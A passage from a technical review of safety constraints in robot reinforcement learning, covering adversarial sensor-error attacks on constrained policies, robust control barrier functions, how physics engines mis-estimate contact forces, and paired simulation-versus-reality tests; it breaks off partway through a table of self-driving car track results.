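- The maximum action difference attack (MAD) picks the observation that changes the policy's choice of action the most.
- The adaptive version (AMAD) does the same, but only in states with a high predicted long-run cost.
- The maximum-cost attack picks the observation that leads to the highest predicted long-run cost.
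- The maximum-reward attack picks the one that leads to the highest predicted long-run reward.

If a sensor error raises a policy's reward above that of the best safe policy, the policy must be breaking the safety limit, because no safe policy can get more reward. A calibration error can do this without an attacker. For example, if a running robot's speed sensor reads low, the robot runs faster, gets more reward and exceeds the speed threshold, and an engineer who watches only the reward will see an improvement.

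Two bounds limit the damage. Let $C_m$ be the highest cost of a single step, $p_s$ the highest probability of entering an unsafe state from state $s$ in one step, and $L$ a measure of how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its input. An error in a single observation raises the expected cost from that state by at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

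If there are errors throughout the run, a policy that had met the limit $d$ has an expected cost of at most

$$d + 2 C_m H L\epsilon\,(1 + 4\gamma H L\epsilon)\,(p_{\max} + \gamma H),$$

where $H$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $p_{\max}$ is the largest $p_s$ of any state.

Both bounds go to zero as the errors do, and both are smaller for policies that react smoothly to their input, but they are numerically very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C_m = 1$, the added cost in the second bound reaches 100, the most any policy can incur, once $L\epsilon$ is about 0.0025. At that point the errors shift only about a quarter of one percent of the policy's action probabilities. Liu and colleagues take the $p_s$ term as a reason to keep a distance from unsafe states, but at this discount factor it adds at most 1 to a bracket that is already 99.

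In the experiments, simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" either ran between two boundaries under a speed limit or circled inside a safe region. The table gives average episode costs for policies trained normally, with random noise, and against the maximum-cost attack.

| Task | Normal training, no attack | Normal training, maximum-reward attack | Noise training, same attack | Adversarial training, same attack |
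|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.2 | 184.1 | 183.9 | 0.02 |
| Drone, run | 0.0 | 78.8 | 33.3 | 13.5 |
| Ant, run | 1.3 | 120.7 | 81.0 | 5.3 |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 89.2 | 95.2 | 9.0 |
| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 11.2 |
| Ant, circle | 4.5 | 80.6 | 54.5 | 9.0 |

In the car's running task, the attack also raised the reward, from 561 to 625. Training with random sensor noise, as ordinary domain randomisation does, gave no protection against this attack in that task or in the circling tasks for the car and the drone, and only partial protection in the other three tasks. For the running drone, this training nearly eliminated the cost under the maximum-cost attack, but the cost under AMAD rose from 1.8 to 31.4. MAD, which earlier work had designed to reduce reward, was poor at raising cost, possibly because a robot that performs badly also stays away from risky regions.

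Adversarial training runs the policy on attacked observations and applies the usual Lagrange multiplier to the resulting cost. The range of the attack grows gradually so that the policy can learn the task first. A policy that meets the limit under the worst possible attack would meet it under every error in the range, but the attacker relies on learned cost estimates and can miss the worst error. For the circling car trained this way, the maximum-cost attack produced a cost of 1.4, while the maximum-reward attack produced a cost of 9.0. Without any attack, policies trained this way also earned between 10% and 56% less reward than normally trained ones.

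A real sensor's errors do not depend on what would hurt the policy most, so the cost of 184 does not predict the cost with a real sensor. But the results show that a policy with almost no cost under perfect observation may have a very high cost after a small observation error, and that testing it with random noise may not reveal this.

### Errors that build up over time

In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that such defences do not account for how errors develop from step to step. In one example, glare on a car's camera grows gradually until the software misclassifies it as lane markings. Slow calibration drift would also fit this description. Their attack limits how much the error can change between steps, but the limit grows with the size of the previous error.

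Their method estimates the worst-case cost without training an attacker. For a policy $\pi$, let $\Omega(s', \pi)$ be the set of all actions that the policy might take in state $s'$ if its observation were off by up to $\epsilon$. The worst-case cost then satisfies

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s',\pi)} Q_{\text{worst}}(s',a')\Big].$$

The formula adds the cost of the current step to the discounted cost of the most harmful action that an observation error could cause next, and repeats this for every later step. To find $\Omega$, the method calculates upper and lower bounds on the policy network's output. Training then keeps this worst-case cost, rather than the ordinary cost, under the limit. Two further constraints make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict, but they matter little when the problem is a faulty sensor.

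The paper defines its central step with a maximum over $\Omega$, but its training loss and proof use a minimum. A minimum would pick the least harmful action and so underestimate the worst case. If the experiments used the loss as printed, the network did not estimate what the paper claims.

It's also unclear how much the link between steps adds. The maximum already allows any error within $\epsilon$ at each step, so it covers gradual drift within that range, and drift poses a new danger only once it exceeds $\epsilon$.

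The experiments again used simulated running and circling tasks. The table compares TCRL with training against the maximum-cost attack. Each cell gives the average cost under the time-linked attack, then under the maximum-cost attack.

| Task | Normal training | Trained against maximum-cost attack | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 75.4 / 76.4 | 25.3 / 8.6 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Ball, run | 241.5 / 10.6 | 29.3 / 4.6 | 1.6 / 6.6 |
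| Car, circle | 2.7 / 25.6 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 2.4 / 7.6 |
| Car, run | 30.8 / 282.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.7 |

In all four tasks, TCRL did best under the time-linked attack and training against the maximum-cost attack did best under that attack, so each method was strongest against the kind of error it was built for. The paper's headline figure, a cost reduction of "up to 190.77 times", compares TCRL with noise-trained policies in the car's running task, where the cost was 0.18 with TCRL and 34.52 with the noise-trained policies. The stronger baseline had a cost of 0.36 in the same task.

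Purely random errors, which are closer to ordinary sensor noise, are often harmless to a policy in simulation, but an engineer can't count on that. When Xu and colleagues also tested normally trained policies with random errors, the cost changed by less than 1 in three tasks but rose from 0 to 54.5 in the car's running task.

### False costs during learning

A wrong cost signal can change the policy only during training, whether in simulation or on the robot. A noiseless force sensor that reads 5 N low changes the cost from 1 to 0 when the true force is between 50 and 55 N, and leaves it correct at all other forces. This error occurs every time the arm presses with a force in that range, so it is the consistent kind that Huang and Zhu analysed for an agent without a cost limit.

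They prove that if no cost is off by more than $e$, no learned long-run cost is off by more than $e/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They use this bound to calculate how much error each decision can tolerate in a reservoir with three water levels and a discount factor of 0.8. At the highest level, the long-run cost is 8.71 for shutting the valve and −26.61 for opening it, where negative costs stand for income from electricity. An attacker who wants the reservoir to overflow has to close this gap of 35.32, so at least one of the two estimates must move by at least half of it, or 17.66. Learning magnifies errors at most fivefold, because $1/(1-0.8) = 5$, so some cost must be off by at least 3.532 before the agent will keep the valve shut. For comparison, the immediate cost of shutting it at that level is 30.

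The tolerance shrinks quickly as the planning horizon grows. With the same gap and a discount factor of 0.99, it would be only 0.18, too small to cover a single missed event when the cost is binary.

A false cost in one state can also cause the agent to act wrongly in another. In the reservoir example, changing the cost at the middle water level can make the agent open the valve at the lowest level, where it should be saving water. An engineer who looks for the faulty reading only in the states where the agent misbehaves may not find it.

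### Adding a margin for measurement error

If engineers can bound the measurement error, they can build that bound into the controller. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do this for systems whose equations of motion are known.

The method starts with a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot driving towards a keep-out line, $h$ can be the distance $x$ to the line in metres.

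An ordinary control barrier function limits how fast $h$ may fall by requiring $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at $h = 0$. With $\alpha(h) = h$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away and up to 0.1 m/s from 0.1 m away, so it slows down as it gets closer and never crosses the line. At each moment, a filter replaces the main controller's proposed action with the closest action that satisfies the condition.

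This works only if the filter knows the state. With an estimate $\hat x$ that may be off by up to $\epsilon$, the robust version requires

$$\dot h(\hat x, u) - \epsilon\,(k_1 + k_2 \lVert u \rVert) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(\hat x)),$$

where $u$ is the action and the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ bound how quickly the terms of the condition change with the state. The subtracted term is the added margin. It can grow with the size of the action, because a wrong state estimate also means a wrong prediction of what the action will do. In the keep-out example, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0$, so the robot's speed may be at most $\hat x - \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 m and the measured distance is 0.5 m, the robot may approach at 0.3 m/s, which is safe even if the true distance is only 0.3 m.

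Suppose the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.3 m, not the assumed maximum of 0.2 m. The robot keeps approaching until the measured distance is close to 0.2 m, when it is already almost 10 cm past the line. In this simple example (derived here, not taken from the paper), the overrun is the difference between the real error and the assumed one. The guarantee no longer applies, and the robot can't detect this from its own readings.

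A generous error bound is safer, but it can leave the controller without any permitted action. The robot at the line can always back away, whereas a two-wheeled Segway has to keep rolling to stay upright. For each state, Dean and colleagues derive an error size below which a permitted action is certain to exist. In practice, they add a slack variable that lets the controller break the condition at a high penalty when it has no better option, so the safety guarantee no longer strictly holds.

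They tested the method on a simulated Segway. When they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, and the robust filter kept it inside. In a second test, a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and pitch from a virtual camera. Again, only the robust filter kept the Segway in the safe set, although the model's largest estimation error, 0.201, slightly exceeded the assumed bound of 0.2. These are single demonstration runs from one starting point, and they estimated the constants in the margin by sampling a grid of states. They also note that machine learning usually aims for a low average error, while the guarantee requires a bound on the error in every state.

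Gaussian noise has no such bound, so an engineer has to choose a cut-off. For the table-wiping arm, allowing for an offset of up to 5 N plus three standard deviations of noise gives a margin of 20 N, so the arm would have to keep its readings below 30 N. Averaging 25 independent readings shrinks the margin to 8 N and lets the arm go up to 42 N. Averaging doesn't reduce the offset, so the arm has to stay below 45 N however many readings it averages.

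### Learning from a history of observations

A policy can use its recent history instead of reacting to one reading at a time. For example, a robot that cannot see its position may be able to infer it from its last few observations and actions. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for this approach when the policy also has a cost limit.

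Their algorithm treats the latest $l+1$ observations and $l$ actions as if they were the state. Anything older is lost, which introduces an error. To bound it, they assume that old information fades: if two robots start with different beliefs about the state and then go through the same action and observation, the distance between their beliefs shrinks to at most $1-\kappa$ times what it was. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the expected cumulative cost under the shortened history then differs from the true one by at most

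$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The remedy is to train with a limit of $d - \delta(l)$ instead of $d$. Every policy that meets the lower limit under the shortened history also meets the original limit in the full problem. Lowering the limit reduces the reward somewhat, but by less as the window gets longer.

The window may have to be long. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, bringing $\delta(l)$ below 1 takes a window of 15 steps. With five possible observations and four actions, as in the paper's experiment, there are more than $10^{20}$ histories of that length, far too many for an algorithm that stores a value for each. In that experiment, on a simulated seven-by-seven grid, longer windows brought both the lost reward and the excess cost closer to zero.

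The main theorem bounds the average excess cost over all policies produced during training. It does not guarantee that the final policy, which an engineer would deploy, meets the limit.

Zaccaria and colleagues also assume that the agent receives the exact cost at every step, even though it cannot see the state, so their guarantee covers poor observations but not poor cost readings. The observation rule stays the same throughout, so a constant sensor offset is harmless in their setting. If the sensor always shows 47 N when the force is 52 N, an agent that receives correct costs learns that a reading of 47 N is too high. But a policy trained in a simulator with a perfect sensor has learned that 47 N is acceptable, and a longer history of readings with the same offset will not necessarily correct it.

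## Why do simulated contacts give different costs from real ones?

A simulator computes contact forces from a simplified model of how two objects touch. These forces have no sensor noise or offsets, but they can be wrong even when the simulated motion is right. A policy can therefore make contact in reality exactly as the simulator predicted and still exceed a force limit.

### How a physics engine computes contact

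When two hard objects collide, their surfaces deform by a fraction of a millimetre and push back for a few thousandths of a second. A physics engine, the part of the simulator that computes motion, would need very short time steps to simulate this, which would make training too slow. Most engines therefore either let the objects overlap slightly or treat the collision as instantaneous.

The simulator Drake lets them overlap. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, give its force law as

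$$f = k\,(1 + b\,\dot\delta)_+\,\delta_+,$$

where $\delta$ is the depth of the overlap, $\dot\delta$ is the speed at which it grows, $k$ is the stiffness and $b$ sets how much energy the contact absorbs. The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero, so the contact can push but never pull. In effect, the objects have a damped spring between them.

A rigid engine is designed to prevent any overlap between objects, so at each time step it computes the impulse that keeps them from moving into each other. An impulse is force multiplied by time, and it determines how much the velocity changes. The engine doesn't compute how the force rises and falls during the collision, so it can only provide the average force, which is the impulse divided by the length of the time step. AGX Dynamics, an industrial engine, works this way. It needs only a coefficient of friction and a coefficient of restitution,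 which sets how much the objects bounce.

Other engines mix the two approaches. Bullet uses rigid contacts, but it may stop before finding a full solution and then use a spring and damper to keep the objects apart. MuJoCo, which is popular in reinforcement learning, starts from rigid contact and softens it, which makes the computation fast and guarantees a unique solution at each step. Acosta and colleagues note that roboticists often choose parameters such as stiffness for speed and may be only vaguely aware of how this affects the physics.

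### One impulse, many forces

Suppose a 1 kg robot drives into a steel post at 0.5 m/s and stops. Stopping it takes an impulse of 0.5 N·s. A rigid engine with a time step of 5 ms spreads this impulse over the whole step and reports a force of 100 N. If the real contact lasts 1 ms, the real force averages 500 N. Under a limit of 150 N, the simulated cost is 0 and the true cost is 1. The robot ends up at rest in both cases, so its motion after the collision gives no hint of the difference. (This example and the other calculations about it are derivations, not published results.)

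If the robot earns reward for speed, training will make the error matter more. The simulated force stays within the 150 N limit up to an impact speed of 0.75 m/s, but the real force at that speed averages 750 N. The real average stays within the limit only up to 0.15 m/s, a fifth of the speed the simulator allows.

A shorter time step doesn't fix this. The same collision has a simulated force of 30 N with a step of 1/60 of a second, 500 N with a step of 1 ms, and 5,000 N with a step of 0.1 ms. The force keeps growing as the step shrinks because a perfectly rigid collision has no duration. An engineer who halves the time step to make the simulation more stable also doubles the simulated force of every impact, which may make a safe policy appear unsafe.

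The average force is also lower than the peak force. If the post behaves like a spring, the force rises along a quarter of a sine wave as the robot slows down, and its peak is $\pi/2$ times its average. So even if the real contact lasts as long as the 5 ms step, the average is 100 N but the peak is 157 N, which is over the limit.

The 1 ms contact time is an assumption, and it is too short for many robot arms. In *Predicting the Post-Impact Velocity of a Robotic Arm via Rigid Multibody Models*, Aouaj, Padois and Saccon (2020) drove a metal probe on a KUKA arm into a hard wooden table and reported that impacts for such arms typically last 5 to 10 ms. At 10 ms, the real force in the example would average 50 N and peak at 79 N, so the simulated 100 N would be too high. The simulated force can be too high or too low depending on how long the real contact lasts, and a rigid engine has no setting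 for contact duration.

In a physics engine with soft contacts, the contact stiffness $k$ sets how long an impact lasts. If the contact absorbs no energy, a mass $m$ arriving at speed $v$ stops after $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{m/k}$ and produces a peak force of $v\sqrt{km}$. The table gives the results for the same 1 kg robot.

| Contact stiffness | Deepest overlap | Time to stop | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
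| 10,800 N/m | 4.8 mm | 15 ms | 52 N |
| 90,000 N/m | 1.7 mm | 5.2 ms | 150 N |
| 2,470,000 N/m | 0.3 mm | 1.0 ms | 785 N |

In all three rows, the robot bounces back at 0.5 m/s. The start of the bounce varies by a few milliseconds, but the peak force varies by a factor of 15. The stiffness of 10,800 N/m is realistic. Acosta and colleagues arrived at it when they tuned Drake to reproduce the motion of a real cube.

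A soft contact also lasts longer. If the cost is 1 for every 5 ms step in contact, a simulation with soft contacts can count several steps when the real robot touches the post for less than one step. Soft contact can therefore make a cost based on duration too high and a cost based on peak force too low.

One way to reduce this mismatch is to limit impulse instead of force, because physics engines that get the velocities right also get the impulses roughly right. But an impulse of 0.5 N·s can be a 500 N blow lasting 1 ms or a gentle 5 N push lasting 100 ms. An impulse limit doesn't distinguish between them, even though the blow is more likely to crack a screen or cause a bruise.

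### Bounces, friction and missed touches

The coefficient of restitution is the speed at which two objects separate, divided by the speed at which they met. A coefficient of 0 means they don't bounce. If the real coefficient is 0.125, the impulse in the example is 0.56 N·s instead of 0.5 N·s, so a simulation without bouncing underestimates it by 11%.

Bouncing affects the number of contacts more than the final speed. In *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (van Steen, Stokbroekx and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm hit a box and pushed it along. The simulation had a restitution of 0, so the arm hit the box once and stayed in contact. The real arm bounced off and hit the box again several times before the two moved together, at about the speed that a single impact without bouncing would have produced. If each collision had a cost of 1, the total cost would be 1 in the simulator and several times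 that in reality.

Errors in simulated friction mainly distort costs on sideways force and on how long objects slide. For the cube, Acosta and colleagues measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 in a tilt test. But the values that best reproduced its motion were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, possibly because they compensated for other errors in each contact model. If a robot presses on a surface with 50 N while sliding, the measured coefficient gives a scraping force of 9 N, while the fitted ones give 5, 11 and 18 N. So fitting a simulator to real motion can make a cost on scraping force less accurate.

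The length of the time step also affects whether the simulator registers a contact. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 1 cm in a 5 ms step. If its path clips a corner for less than 1 cm, the robot may be clear of the corner at both the start and end of the step, and the simulator records no collision unless it also checks the path in between.

A cost on impact speed is less sensitive to the contact model, because the model doesn't affect the robot's speed just before the first contact. But an error in where that contact happens still changes the speed. Suppose a robot brakes at 2 m/s² and really touches a cabinet at 0.5 m/s. If the simulated cabinet is 2 cm too shallow, the simulated robot brakes for another 2 cm and touches it at 0.41 m/s. After the first contact, errors in restitution and friction affect the speed of every later one.

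### Simplified shapes

Physics engines simplify shapes because checking detailed ones for contact takes too much time and memory. Detailed surface models of a nut and bolt, for example, may contain 10,000 to 50,000 triangles, and the engine would have to check every triangle of one part against every triangle of the other. *Factory* (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022) compares the usual alternatives. A convex hull is the tightest shape without dents around an object, so it fills in the threads completely. Splitting the object into several convex pieces keeps some of the dents, but it can leave artefacts on the surface, push objects in the wrong direction and make them snag on edges that don't exist. Each snag can add a false collision or a false force to the simulated cost.

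*Factory* instead uses a signed distance function, a grid that stores how far each point is from the surface and whether it lies inside or outside the object. This represents threads well. The method's main weakness is that it creates only one contact point per triangle, so objects can sink into large flat surfaces made of few triangles.

Even then, a small nut on a bolt produces about 16,000 contact points, which is too many for simulating a thousand such pairs at once. The engine groups nearby points that face the same way and keeps about 300. In principle, a few well-chosen forces can have the same total force and turning effect as many small ones, so the reduction need not change the motion or a cost based on total force. But a cost that counts contact points would fall by 98%, and a cost based on the force at any single point would rise, because each remaining point carries the load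 of many.

The shape files can also be wrong before any simplification. Narang and colleagues found that the public models of a standard set of assembly parts did not follow real tolerances. The models of a network plug and its socket overlapped, so the simulated parts would collide when fully plugged in. They redesigned the parts and noted that such errors lead to unstable or inaccurate motion however good the physics engine is.

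### What tests against real impacts measured

Acosta and colleagues used 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each of the physics engines Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, they searched for the stiffness, damping and friction that best reproduced the cube's path. The errors below are therefore close to the lowest each engine can produce on these tosses.

| Engine | Average position error (share of cube width) | Average rotation error |
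|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° |

The rotation errors had standard deviations of 20° or more. In Drake and Bullet, the cube bounced too little, so it occasionally slid where the real cube bounced, and it landed on a different face. MuJoCo produced longer contacts with lower peak forces than the other two engines, and changing its parameters did not improve its average. A simulated cost based on peak force therefore depends on the choice of engine.

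The same paper tested Drake and MuJoCo on 22 landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. It left out Bullet because Bullet doesn't model the inertia of the motors and gears. The researchers started each simulation just before touchdown, applied the recorded motor torques, and compared 50 ms of motion. Both engines reproduced the speeds of the main load-bearing joints well, including how quickly these speeds changed during the impact. They were less accurate when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet and twisted. This may be because both engines represented the contact as separate points, which can't resist twisting, whereas a real foot touches the ground over an area and can resist it.

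For both the cube and the robot, a wide range of contact parameters gave nearly the same motion, and Acosta and colleagues conclude that engineers don't need to identify these parameters extensively. That helps when a policy only has to move correctly, but it is a problem when the policy must also stay under a force limit. In the spring model above, raising the stiffness a hundredfold raises the peak force tenfold, so if a range of stiffnesses fits the recorded motion equally well, engineers can't determine the peak force from the recording. The cube data also had only 148 frames per second, or one every 6.8 ms, and a whole collision can happen between two frames.

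A more recent test by van Steen and colleagues involved a robot hitting objects rather than the ground. In one task, a single Franka arm hit an object and pushed it along. In the other, two arms grabbed the object between them. The objects were a parcel, a box of cat food and a pack of juice bottles, weighing 0.6 to 2.2 kg. The researchers tested how well AGX Dynamics predicts the arm's speed after impact. They couldn't measure this speed directly because the arm vibrates after a collision, and its controller is already correcting the speed by the time the vibration fades. So they gave the controller five target speeds, from 80% to 120% of the prediction, and measured its total correction for each. They took the target that needed no net correction as their estimate of the natural speed after impact.

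Over 450 trials, the prediction was off by 3.55% on average, with averages of 3.1% for pushing and 4.0% for grabbing. The largest error was 11%, for a parcel that the arms grabbed at higher speed. The average error rose to 6.0% when the simulation ignored how Franka's low-level controller reduces the motors' apparent inertia.

These percentages refer to the speed after the impact, while the impulse depends on the change in speed. In one set of pushes, the arm slowed from 0.7 to 0.534 m/s, and the simulation overestimated the final speed by only 1.8%. It therefore predicted a drop of about 0.156 m/s instead of 0.166, which makes the impulse on the arm roughly 6% too low (calculated from the published figures). That is still accurate enough for many purposes, but the accuracy doesn't extend to the force, because the method deliberately ignores how long the impact lasts. The arms also had silicone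 covers, which lower the peak force, to keep the impacts from tripping the robot's safety limits.

Unlike these two tests, *Factory* compared simulated contact forces with measured ones, though not for the same contacts. Narang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to tighten a nut, then compared its fingertip forces with an existing dataset of people tightening or loosening nuts with a wrench that contained a force sensor. The maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero for identical ones, was 0.013, compared with roughly 0.1 to 1 for less related tasks. The robot's forces fell in the middle of the human range but varied much less.

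This comparison shows that the simulated forces have a plausible size, but not that any particular simulated contact has the right force, because the hands, tools and movements were all different. If an engine halved the force of every contact, a robot that pushed twice as hard could still match the human distribution. Narang and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't guarantee transfer to a real robot. For a cost limit, an engineer would need a paired test, in which the simulated and the real robot make the same movement against the same object and a fast force sensor records the real peak.

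### A force threshold that engineers can reset

If simulated forces may be wrong, one option is to train a policy whose force limit can change after training. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, did this for assembly tasks in which a robot has to feel its way because it knows the position of a part only to within 5 mm. Their policy receives a force threshold $F_{\text{th}}$ as an extra input, along with its estimate of the contact force. During training, the reward at each step includes the penalty

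$$R = -\beta \,\max\big(0,\; \lVert F \rVert - F_{\text{th}}\big),$$

where $F$ is the contact force in the simulator and $\beta$ is 0.2 for inserting a peg and 0.05 for fitting a gear or threading a nut. The penalty uses the simulator's exact force, while the policy sees a noisy version. The threshold varies between 5 and 10 N in training, so the policy learns to press more or less hard depending on its value. Training also randomises friction, the weight of the parts and the controller's gains, which determine how hard the arm pushes for a given position error.

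This is a penalty with a fixed weight, not a cost limit. With $\beta = 0.05$, exceeding the threshold by 5 N for one step reduces the reward by 0.25, while reaching a successful state adds a bonus of 1. A policy may therefore get a higher return by exceeding the threshold if doing so helps it reach a successful state.

Each entry below gives the success rate, the average force and the average of each trial's highest force over 45 trials on a real Franka arm. IndustReal is an earlier method whose policies don't sense force.

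| Task | FORGE | FORGE trained without the penalty, same gains | IndustReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 84%, 5.5 N, 12.8 N | 71%, 10.7 N, 16.6 N | 82%, 9.5 N, 21.2 N |
| Gear | 98%, 8.0 N, 15.1 N | 73%, 9.5 N, 15.7 N | 87%, 9.8 N, 20.5 N |
| Nut | 69%, 7.8 N, 14.5 N | Nut always slipped out | 36%, 12.6 N, 22.3 N |

FORGE was gentler than IndustReal in all three tasks, but its peak forces averaged 12.8 to 15.1 N, well above the highest threshold it had trained with. For the gear, the penalty lowered the peak by only 0.6 N. Using lower controller gains and no penalty gave lower peaks than FORGE for the peg and the gear (11.9 and 11.0 N), but the robot succeeded less often.

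Noseworthy and colleagues also varied the gains on the real robot and report that FORGE kept the average force in each trial within a threshold of 7.5 N. Engineers can't rely on this result if they need to limit peak force. It is also unclear how much of any force above the threshold comes from cost mismatch, since a policy with a soft penalty may exceed the threshold in simulation too.

Timing is another reason to expect high peaks. The policy acts 15 times a second, or about every 67 ms, so a collision lasting 5 to 10 ms can end before the policy can respond. It can limit a steady push by reacting to the measured force, but it has to approach slowly to limit an impact.

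The adjustable threshold was most useful when nobody knew the required force in advance. The researchers tested this with a snap-fit buckle that needs 15 N to close. The robot started with a threshold of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N whenever an attempt ended without the policy predicting success. The buckle closed in all ten trials. In nine, it closed on the third attempt, at a threshold of 17.5 N. In the other, it closed on the second attempt, at a threshold of 12.5 N, so the policy must have exceeded the threshold. The policy failed to detect success in two of the ten trials.

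For a safety limit, an engineer would instead lower the threshold until the measured peak forces are acceptable. If the simulator's forces are consistently too low, this corrects for the error without retraining, as long as the new threshold stays within the range the policy trained on. The adjustment relies on the robot's own force estimate, so a sensor that reads low would make the robot press too hard here too.

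### Leaving the size of the force out of the simulation

*TDC* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes simulated forces from training. It separates the direction in which a robot should yield from how strongly it should push or yield. For example, a robot wiping a whiteboard should press against the board with a set force, hold its course firmly along the surface, and let the eraser tilt to lie flat. Which behavior applies in each direction depends on the board's position and orientation, which a simulator can represent accurately. The right stiffness and pressing force depend on contact physics, so a person sets them on the real robot.

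The policy learns by imitating 2,000 simulated demonstrations per task, not by reinforcement learning. From camera images and the arm's position, it predicts where the hand should go, how to align a set of axes with the task, and whether each axis should have force control, high stiffness or low stiffness. The robot's controller behaves like a spring between the hand and its commanded position. If an obstacle holds the hand a distance $x$ from that position along an axis with stiffness $K$, the hand pushes on it with a steady force of $Kx$. Yang and colleagues set the low stiffness to 50 and the high stiffness to 200. Taken as newtons per metre, these values give a force of 1 N on a low-stiffness axis and 4 N on a high-stiffness one for a position error of 2 cm. These forces come from the robot's settings, not from simulated contact forces.

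On a real Franka arm, TDC succeeded in 95% of 80 trials across four tasks: opening a microwave, inserting a peg, wiping a whiteboard and opening a door. When a person pushed the object during the task, TDC succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. With the same trained policy but equal stiffness in all directions, the robot succeeded in 36% to 65% of undisturbed trials, depending on the stiffness.

The comparisons with other methods also give recent evidence that simulated forces transfer poorly to reality. Two methods that use force measurements succeeded in only 1% and 5% of undisturbed trials after training on simulated demonstrations. In whiteboard wiping, one of them, ForceVLA, succeeded in 100% of trials when trained on real demonstrations but 5% when trained on simulated ones. Policies that learned from simulated demonstrations but ignored force succeeded in 41% to 71% of trials, so differences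 between simulated and real images can't explain most of the failures. These success rates don't measure how far off the simulated forces were.

TDC has no cost limit, and its controller can still push too hard if the predicted direction is wrong. It failed in 6 of 100 trials, and in four of these, misaligned axes caused excessive force that triggered a safety stop. Success also depends on the manual stiffness settings. In microwave opening, the robot succeeded in 85% of trials when the high stiffness was four times the low one, but in only 40% when it was sixteen times the low one. A single setting also has to suit the whole task, from first touch to final push.

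The same division could help with a cost limit in reinforcement learning, although Yang and colleagues don't propose this. The simulated cost would cover only geometry, such as entering a forbidden zone or touching the wrong object, and the controller on the real robot would limit the force. Contact stiffness and time steps would then affect the cost much less. But the simulator would still need accurate shapes, and a controller that limits steady pushing does not by itself limit the force of a fast impact.

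## How often do simulation and reality disagree about what is unsafe?

A paired test runs the same policy or scenario in simulation and in reality and compares the results. Most paired tests in robotics compare success rates. A few count collisions or near misses, and very few compare the kind of cost that a CMDP limits.

### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether scores in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, predict scores on a real robot. They set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned each with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. They then ran nine trained policies on the same 15 trips in the room and in its virtual copy, three times each, for 810 runs. A run was a success if, in at most 200 steps, the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal and signalled that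 it had arrived.

With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. For SPL, a score that gives successful trips more credit for shorter routes, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order on the real robot.

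One reason was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies learned to use this to get around obstacles. The real robot had bump sensors that made it stop on contact. Habitat also measured the length of a slide as a straight line from start to end, so a robot that slid around a corner was scored as if it had gone straight through the wall.

Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with and without sliding, at 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. The simulator matched reality best with no sliding and no noise. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell to 5.

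These improved figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies. Nine policies are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75. When almost every simulated score is close to 100%, there is also little variation for the real scores to correlate with.

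Policies trained with sliding did not consistently do worse on the real robot than those trained without it. The three trained with sliding had real SPL scores of 0.58 to 0.64, while the six trained without it ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. The harm from training with sliding was clearer in a larger set of simulated buildings, where switching sliding off lowered the three policies' scores from 0.56–0.66 to 0.32–0.36.

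This study assigned no cost to collisions. The researchers ended a trip after 40 collisions to protect the robot, but they compared only success and route length, so the correlations don't measure how well Habitat predicts the number of collisions.

### A car and a hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) directly compared safety in simulation and on a test track in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A run is unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 m of the pedestrian. They simulated 1,294 versions with different timings, and 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven of the 1,294 to repeat on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

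| Test | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 m (collision), 2.24 m, 4.02 m, 6.19 m |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 2.44 m, 3.24 m, 1.58 m, 2.24 m |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 m, 7.89 m |
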